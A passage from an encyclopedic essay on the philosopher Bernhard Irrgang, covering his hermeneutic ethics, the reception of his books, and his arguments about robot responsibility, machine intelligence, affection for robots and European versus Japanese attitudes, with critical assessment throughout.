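Irrgang applied the same method to ethics, first in an article, *Hermeneutik und Ethik* (2000), and then at length in the book *Hermeneutische Ethik*. He describes hermeneutic ethics as the art of getting one's bearings. The person who has to decide first interprets the situation and works out which descriptions of it are legitimate, instead of deducing an answer from a principle or looking up a similar case. Irrgang's motto is "both–and", not "either–or". He also calls this ethics "zetetic", from the Greek for seeking, a name the ancient sceptics used for themselves. It means staying open and ready to revise a judgement when facts are uncertain or values conflict, an attitude that recalls his thesis on scepticism.

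Irrgang moves from interpreting technology to judging it with a practical syllogism, in which a norm and a description together lead to a conclusion about what to do. Suppose the norm is that nobody may expose tenants to a serious risk of fire to save money, and the description is that certain cladding panels burn and people will be asleep on the twenty floors behind them. It follows that the builder must not use the panels. The same panels might be harmless on a garden shed. Hermeneutics helps with the description, because someone has to find out how people live with a technology, but it does not supply the norm. For norms, Irrgang refers to professional codes, ethical rules, economic rules and the law, and he wants designers to aim at what is ecologically and socially compatible. He doesn't show how anyone could derive these standards from interpreting technology.

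He also insisted that when a risky technology might have solved an urgent problem, people who forgo it out of caution owe a justification, just like people who use it. He made a similar argument for gene-edited plants in 2017. The demand is fair, since doing nothing also harms people. It is harder to reconcile with an ethics of revisable judgements, because some decisions, such as releasing an organism that spreads, can't be revised.

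By then he was also warning against letting economics decide. In *Ethische Hermeneutik zwischen technologischer Globalisierung und ökonomisch-utilitaristischem Diktat*, a chapter in a book on international business, Irrgang (2017) set out to distinguish the levels on which people evaluate technology. The *Diktat* ("dictate") in the title is that of utilitarian economics.

Rohbeck saw the Christian view of the human being behind this ethics but doesn't say how it guided Irrgang. The table of contents of *Hermeneutische Ethik* contains some hints. Irrgang bases his ethics on an account of human beings as persons who realize their freedom in what they do, and he calls for solidarity and tolerance between cultures. Both a Catholic moral theologian and a nonreligious Kantian would recognize this idea of a free person who owes something to others. Although the 1996 article appeared in a yearbook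 of Christian social ethics, it has no theological premise. Irrgang's faith probably shaped his picture of the human being more than it supplied steps in his arguments.

### Reviewers, colleagues and publishers

Siby K. George published a four-page review of *Handling technical Power* in the journal *AI & Society* in 2017. The book's publisher, Steiner, quotes him as calling Irrgang's arguments "important, provocative, positive and critical" and as saying that probably no other book in the field smoothly merges so many divergent perspectives. Steiner's excerpt, which appears on a page meant to sell the book, omits text between the two remarks and includes no objections. The remark about merging perspectives can also be read as a warning, because a smooth merger can hide disagreements that readers need to know about, as it does in Irrgang's treatment of Aristotle.

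The same caution applies to Steiner's page for *Posthumanes Menschsein?*, one of the robot books, which quotes the American philosopher of technology Albert Borgmann praising Irrgang's common sense. Borgmann's opinion is some evidence, but the publisher chose the quotation.

Tripathi's volume of essays, *Critics of Technological Lifeworld*, is even less independent, because Irrgang's research assistant edited it for Irrgang's own series. Its publisher, Peter Lang, puts Irrgang alongside Borgmann, Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek, three of the best-known philosophers of technology, and calls him a leading figure in Germany, Latin America and South Asia. The volume's reviewer, Somasekharan, was Irrgang's translator.

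Reviewers with no such obvious ties discussed several of the other books. Claudia Paganini reviewed *Internetethik* in 2012. The bioethics volume got two short reviews that year, one by Zimmermann-Acklin (2012) in *Ethik in der Medizin* and one in *Theologische Revue*. A review of *Projektmedizin* followed in 2015 in *Ethica*, which had published an article by Irrgang in 1994. Most of this attention came from ethics and theology, the fields he had started in, so it is weak evidence of his standing among philosophers of technology. The longest treatment appeared in the year of his death, when *Philosophischer Literaturanzeiger* published nineteen pages on two of his late books, one on robot consciousness and one on implicit knowledge in the design of AI and biotechnology.

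## What did he argue about robots and artificial intelligence?

In *Posthumanes Menschsein?* (2005; roughly, "A posthuman way of being human?"), Irrgang addresses the idea that technology might replace human beings. Posthumanists ask what could come after the human being as we now understand it, and transhumanists want to get there by technical means. According to the publisher, Irrgang surveys the main positions in literature, artificial intelligence, robotics and human genetics, which Americans were debating intensely at the time and Germans much less. He concludes that replacing people is not a defensible goal for technology, and that engineers should aim for intelligent cooperation between people and machines.

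It is hard for a robot to cooperate with people without also replacing some of them. A welding robot cooperates with the technician who sets it up, but it replaces the welder. Irrgang therefore needs a view of which work people should keep. Nine years later, in his chapter for the robotics volume, he asks why anyone should build a universal robot when there are people who can do its work. He prefers machines built for particular jobs, such as work in space, where human lives would be at risk. This preference rests on his distinction between routine production and creative practice.

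### Action without an acting subject

The chapter, "Robotics as a Future Vision for Hypermodern Technologies" in Funk and Irrgang, has the argument in its most compact form:

1. Machines can take over routine production, as spinning and weaving machines did in the Industrial Revolution.
2. They can do so because engineers separate the pattern of an action, meaning its goal and its sequence of steps, from the person who used to carry it out. They then build the pattern into a device.
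3. A robot has many more such patterns than a loom and may even learn some, but it works within a frame that its makers have given it. It cannot give itself instructions.
4. A robot can therefore show the outward signs of an action although nobody in the machine is acting.
5. So it remains an instrument, and the people who design it are responsible for it.

Irrgang gives the example of a robot instructed to collect items on Mars. An observer who sees it drive up to a rock, grip it and drop it into a box can say what the robot is doing and why, but Irrgang holds that only the engineers, not the robot, wanted the rock.

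He adds that an automatic loom and a humanoid robot are not fundamentally different, since both are automata. This does not follow, because a difference of degree can become large enough to matter, as an example in his own chapter shows. After losing to the chess computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov concluded that enough quantity turns into quality, at least in chess, because the machine had found by calculation moves that a human player would have needed a feeling for the game to find. Irrgang reports this but doesn't consider how it applies to his comparison of the loom and the robot.

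### Who answers for the robot?

Irrgang had addressed responsibility in "Ethical acts (action) in robotics", a paper for a July 2005 conference on computer ethics in Enschede, the Netherlands. The online magazine *Ubiquity* published a version in September 2006. Windisch (2019) analyses that version closely in *Roboter als moral agents und das Kriterium der moralischen Verantwortung*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna. Windisch finds that several standard works on machine ethics cite the *Ubiquity* version, including Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*.

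In the paper, Irrgang separates causing something from having to answer for it. A loose roof tile may cause an injury, but only the owner who neglected the roof has to answer for it. Irrgang holds that a robot, like the tile, can cause harm but does not have to answer for it. He also argues that people can take responsibility for a technical system only if they can control it, and that nobody should build a technology that is completely out of control and could do serious damage.

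He notes in the same paper that societies leave more and more decisions to information systems because people cannot respond quickly enough. If so, nobody can approve each decision as the system makes it. People would have only weaker forms of control, such as setting limits beforehand and being able to switch the system off, and it is uncertain whether that is enough for the kind of responsibility he wants.

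Windisch objects that Irrgang measures machines against human abilities throughout, and so never really considers whether a robot might bear some responsibility itself. The objection is partly fair. Irrgang excludes robots because they do not experience anything from a point of view of their own, but he would need to show that responsibility requires such a point of view. Courts fine companies, which don't experience anything either. Irrgang could reply that people run the company, which is roughly what he says about robots.

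Irrgang is more definite in *Intersubjectivity, “Other Intelligences” and the Philosophical Constitution of the Human-Robotics-Interaction* (2008), where he writes that the programmer who created the action pattern is responsible for its consequences, "and not the robot". In a very similar sentence in the 2006 version, he describes the consequences as "attributable to the robot". Windisch takes this to mean only that the robot caused them. The wording may also be a mistake in the English, since nothing else in the paper supports the idea that a robot can be held responsible.

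### Three kinds of intelligence

In both the 2008 paper and the 2014 chapter, Irrgang distinguishes three kinds of intelligence besides one's own:

- **Human intelligence:** other people, who are conscious and aware of themselves, their future and their death.
- **Natural intelligence:** animals, which are conscious and perhaps self-conscious.
- **Artificial intelligence:** machines that operate autonomously, without consciousness or any model of themselves.

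Irrgang argued in 2008 that robots, animals and human beings relate to their surroundings differently. A robot behaves within a frame supplied by a technician, while an animal's frame comes from nature. Human beings act within a "horizon", which they partly shape themselves and which shifts as they move. Suppose a robot and a nurse must each lift a patient out of bed. The robot needs to know his weight and position. The nurse may notice that he has been crying and decide that getting up can wait, even though the task description didn't mention crying.

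Irrgang also describes the difference in terms of grammatical persons. In the first person I feel my own hand, in the second person I meet you as somebody with feelings and intentions, and in the third person I observe a thing from outside. He says that children begin to see others as persons when they are between nine and twelve months old. In his view, animals have only the first-person perspective, and robots have no perspective at all. We can describe a robot's behaviour completely from outside because it has no inner experience. Denying animals the second-person perspective is odd, since a dog that watches its owner's face seems to treat her as more than a thing.

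From this he concludes in 2014 that there is no algorithmic simulation of implicit knowledge. A robot can detect what its body is doing but cannot develop a feeling for that body. His chapter opens with an example that makes this plausible. A service robot easily opens a door but is helpless once the frame has warped and the door sticks. Most people would lean on the door and lift the handle a little, without having learned a rule for it.

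In the 2008 paper he is more cautious. He says only that there is a limit to how far implicit knowledge can be formalized, and he grants that people have already built part of their practical know-how into machines. This fits his account of the loom better, because the inventors of weaving machines had to capture some of the weavers' manual skill.

### Affection for robots

Researchers in "affective computing" try to make computers recognize and respond to emotion. Irrgang thought that software which really understood a user's feelings remained science fiction, but that users could grow fond of a machine anyway. He compared this to what he called the "pet syndrome". He argued that we feel with other people partly because of mirror neurons, nerve cells that respond to what others do as well as to what we do ourselves, and that we extend this sympathy to substitutes such as a beloved pet or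 a robot.

Irrgang argues that a robot needn't look human to help people. He describes Flobi, a robot at the University of Bielefeld with the big round eyes and small chin of a cartoon character, and a project there with the German Aerospace Center to have robots motivate astronauts to exercise. He suggests that a childlike or cartoon-like robot may also be the best choice for the care of old people, and adds that nobody should have a service robot forced on them.

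Irrgang's comparison of robots with pets leaves out a difference that matters elsewhere in his argument. He classifies dogs, but not robots, as conscious, so only the dog can be glad to see its owner. An old man who loves his dog is right to think the dog can love him back. If he has dementia and thinks the same of a robot, its designers have encouraged a mistake. Irrgang doesn't discuss whether that is acceptable, or whether the comfort might justify it.

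### Europe and Japan

In the same chapter Irrgang contrasts European and Japanese attitudes to robots. He says Europeans thought of mechanism as unnatural. Automata in European stories tend to acquire a terrible life of their own, and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and E.T.A. Hoffmann's tales express a fear of what inventors might let loose. Europeans also value work highly and see robots as machines that take it away. In Japan the robot came out of folk culture and myth. Mechanical dolls appear in a Japanese collection of tales from 1110, and the comic-book robot Astro Boy is a child with a soul. Irrgang argues that the Japanese therefore find humanoid robots friendly and accept them more easily.

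He gives very little evidence for this. His history of robots in Japan comes from one study, A. Wißnet's *Roboter in Japan* (2007). Much of his material on current machines, in Japan and elsewhere, comes from the magazine *Technology Review*, including his examples of high-tech toilets, which he treats as forerunners of the service robot. His account of Europe relies mainly on an anthology, an article in a popular science magazine and his own 2005 book. He refers readers to Maika Nakao's chapter in the same volume for Astro Boy. He gives no reference for his remarks on Japan's ageing population and cites no survey of what Germans or Japanese think of robots.

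Some of his examples suggest the opposite. Older Japanese people were slow to accept a communication robot called ifbot, and he expects that robots helping with dressing or washing would make people uncomfortable. Trials of the service robot Twendy-One, which Shigeki Sugano developed in Tokyo, had dampened hopes of a robot in every home.

The Japanese-German Center Berlin (JDZB) partly confirms his account. Since 2002 the Japanese government has included robots for older workers and people in need of care in its strategy papers, citing the ageing population and the positive image of robotics. That image was evidently real enough for officials to rely on. But a government that promotes an industry also helps to make its products popular, and Irrgang mentions that Japan preferred robots to foreign workers when labour was short. Folk tales may therefore explain less of the difference than he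 thought.

### What machines cannot do and what they cannot be

Some of Irrgang's claims are about what robots can do. He says that they cannot instruct themselves and that no algorithm can simulate implicit knowledge, and an engineer could refute either claim by building a machine that does it. Other claims, such as that a robot has no consciousness and is not a subject, are about what a robot is, so no demonstration of skill can refute them. Irrgang often moves between the two kinds of claim without saying so.

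In *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) make a related distinction between the descriptive use of "autonomy" in robotics and its normative use for human beings. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in that nobody steers it, but this does not imply that it has a right to make its own decisions.

Irrgang's claims about machines' abilities have aged badly. One of them, that machines have no model of themselves, was doubtful even when he made it. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson had presented a four-legged robot in 2006 that worked out the arrangement of its own parts by moving them. When they removed part of a leg, it revised its model and found a new way to walk. Irrgang may have meant that machines have no sense of self, but that isn't a claim about abilities.

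His view of implicit knowledge assumes that a programmer must write down whatever a machine is to know. But the programmers of a learning system write down only how it should learn. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaGo Zero the rules of the board game Go and no human games to study. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Nobody could have written out as a set of rules what it had learned about good positions, just as the plasterer can tell when a wall is ready but cannot teach this by description.

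The AI agents of 2026 also give reason to doubt the third step of his argument. A user gives such an agent a goal in ordinary language, and the agent divides it into smaller tasks, writes and runs the software it needs, and tries another approach when one fails. In any sense an engineer would recognize, the agent is giving itself instructions. The third step still holds to the extent that people usually set the overall goal and have always built the system that pursues it.

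This changes the case for holding designers responsible. In 2008 Irrgang blamed the programmer because she had created the action pattern, but she may never have seen a pattern that the system developed itself. His 2005 rule fits such systems better because it depends on whether people could control what they built. Under that rule, she would be at fault for releasing a system whose behaviour she could not keep within safe limits, regardless of who or what produced the pattern.

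Irrgang could answer that AlphaGo Zero did not learn as people do, because it did not experience the games. He said much the same in 2014 about robots that learn patterns of behaviour, arguing that what they acquire is not human knowledge because they lack the first- and second-person perspectives. This answer is consistent, but it makes experience part of the definition of knowledge. A robot could then free the jammed door and still lack knowledge in his sense, so the answer no longer gives any reason to expect a machine to fail at a particular task.

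Irrgang was right not to accept behaviour as proof of consciousness. Better performance does little to settle whether a machine is conscious, because a program that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing will produce convincing sentences about pain whether or not it feels any. We have other evidence that a dog feels pain, such as the fact that its nervous system is much like ours and that we share a common ancestor.

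He was less successful in showing that robots cannot be subjects. The fact that people make them for a purpose does not prove this, since a couple may have a child in order to have an heir for the farm, and that child is still a subject. In the 2008 paper he also holds that we can only attribute mental states to others, not describe them. If so, he can say that we have no good reason to attribute consciousness to a robot, but he cannot simply report that it has none. In the 2006 text he writes that robots can "by no means" reach a consciousness of their actions, while in a similar passage of 2014 he writes that it is "not sure" whether they can. Both versions might translate a German phrase such as "by no means certain", which would make him more cautious than the earlier English suggests.

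Other German-speaking thinkers have tied consciousness to life. *Ohne Leben kein Bewusstsein* ("No consciousness without life"; Fuchs and Wendland, 2020) opened a podcast series from a research project on whether AI might become conscious. The principle in its title would give a clearer reason than the comparison with a loom to deny that present-day robots are conscious. It would still need an argument that only living things can feel, as would Irrgang's emphasis on the lived body.

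### The late writings on AI

Irrgang (2020) returned to these questions in the 322-page *Roboterbewusstsein, automatisiertes Entscheiden und Transhumanismus* ("Robot consciousness, automated decision-making and transhumanism"). According to its subtitle, the book examines "anthropomorphizations" of AI, the habit of crediting it with human features, in light of an evolutionary and phenomenological account of the lived body. He evidently still thought that people read consciousness into robots. The evolutionary part connects the book with his 1993 textbook.

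A second late book, *Vom impliziten technischen Wissen zum technologischen Design von KI und Biotechnologie* ("From implicit technical knowledge to the technological design of AI and biotechnology"), had appeared by 2024, when *Philosophischer Literaturanzeiger* reviewed the two together. *Technikvertrauen und autonom-intelligente Technologie* ("Trust in technology and autonomous intelligent technology") is probably earlier than its title suggests, since RelBib lists it without a date between works of 2010 and 2011.

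Irrgang turned from robots to scientific research in his seven-page article *Datenzentrierte Biologie und KI* (2022). He argues that AI and biotechnology have together changed how scientists work over the past forty years, and calls the result "technoresearch". He traces it to an "algorithmic turn", part of a shift from cybernetics, the classical theory of self-regulating systems, to synergetics, a theory of complex systems that change over time. He sees a new style of thinking in this, and disagrees with those who had claimed that scientists with enough data would no longer need theories.

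His interests had moved from humanoid robots towards automated decisions and data, and he gave algorithms a larger part in the growth of knowledge than he had in 2014. He seems not to have changed his mind about whether a machine can be a subject. TU Dresden lists an anthropology centred on the lived body, which he developed in debate with AI, among his research topics for 2014 to 2019, and the subtitle of the 2020 book describes the same project.
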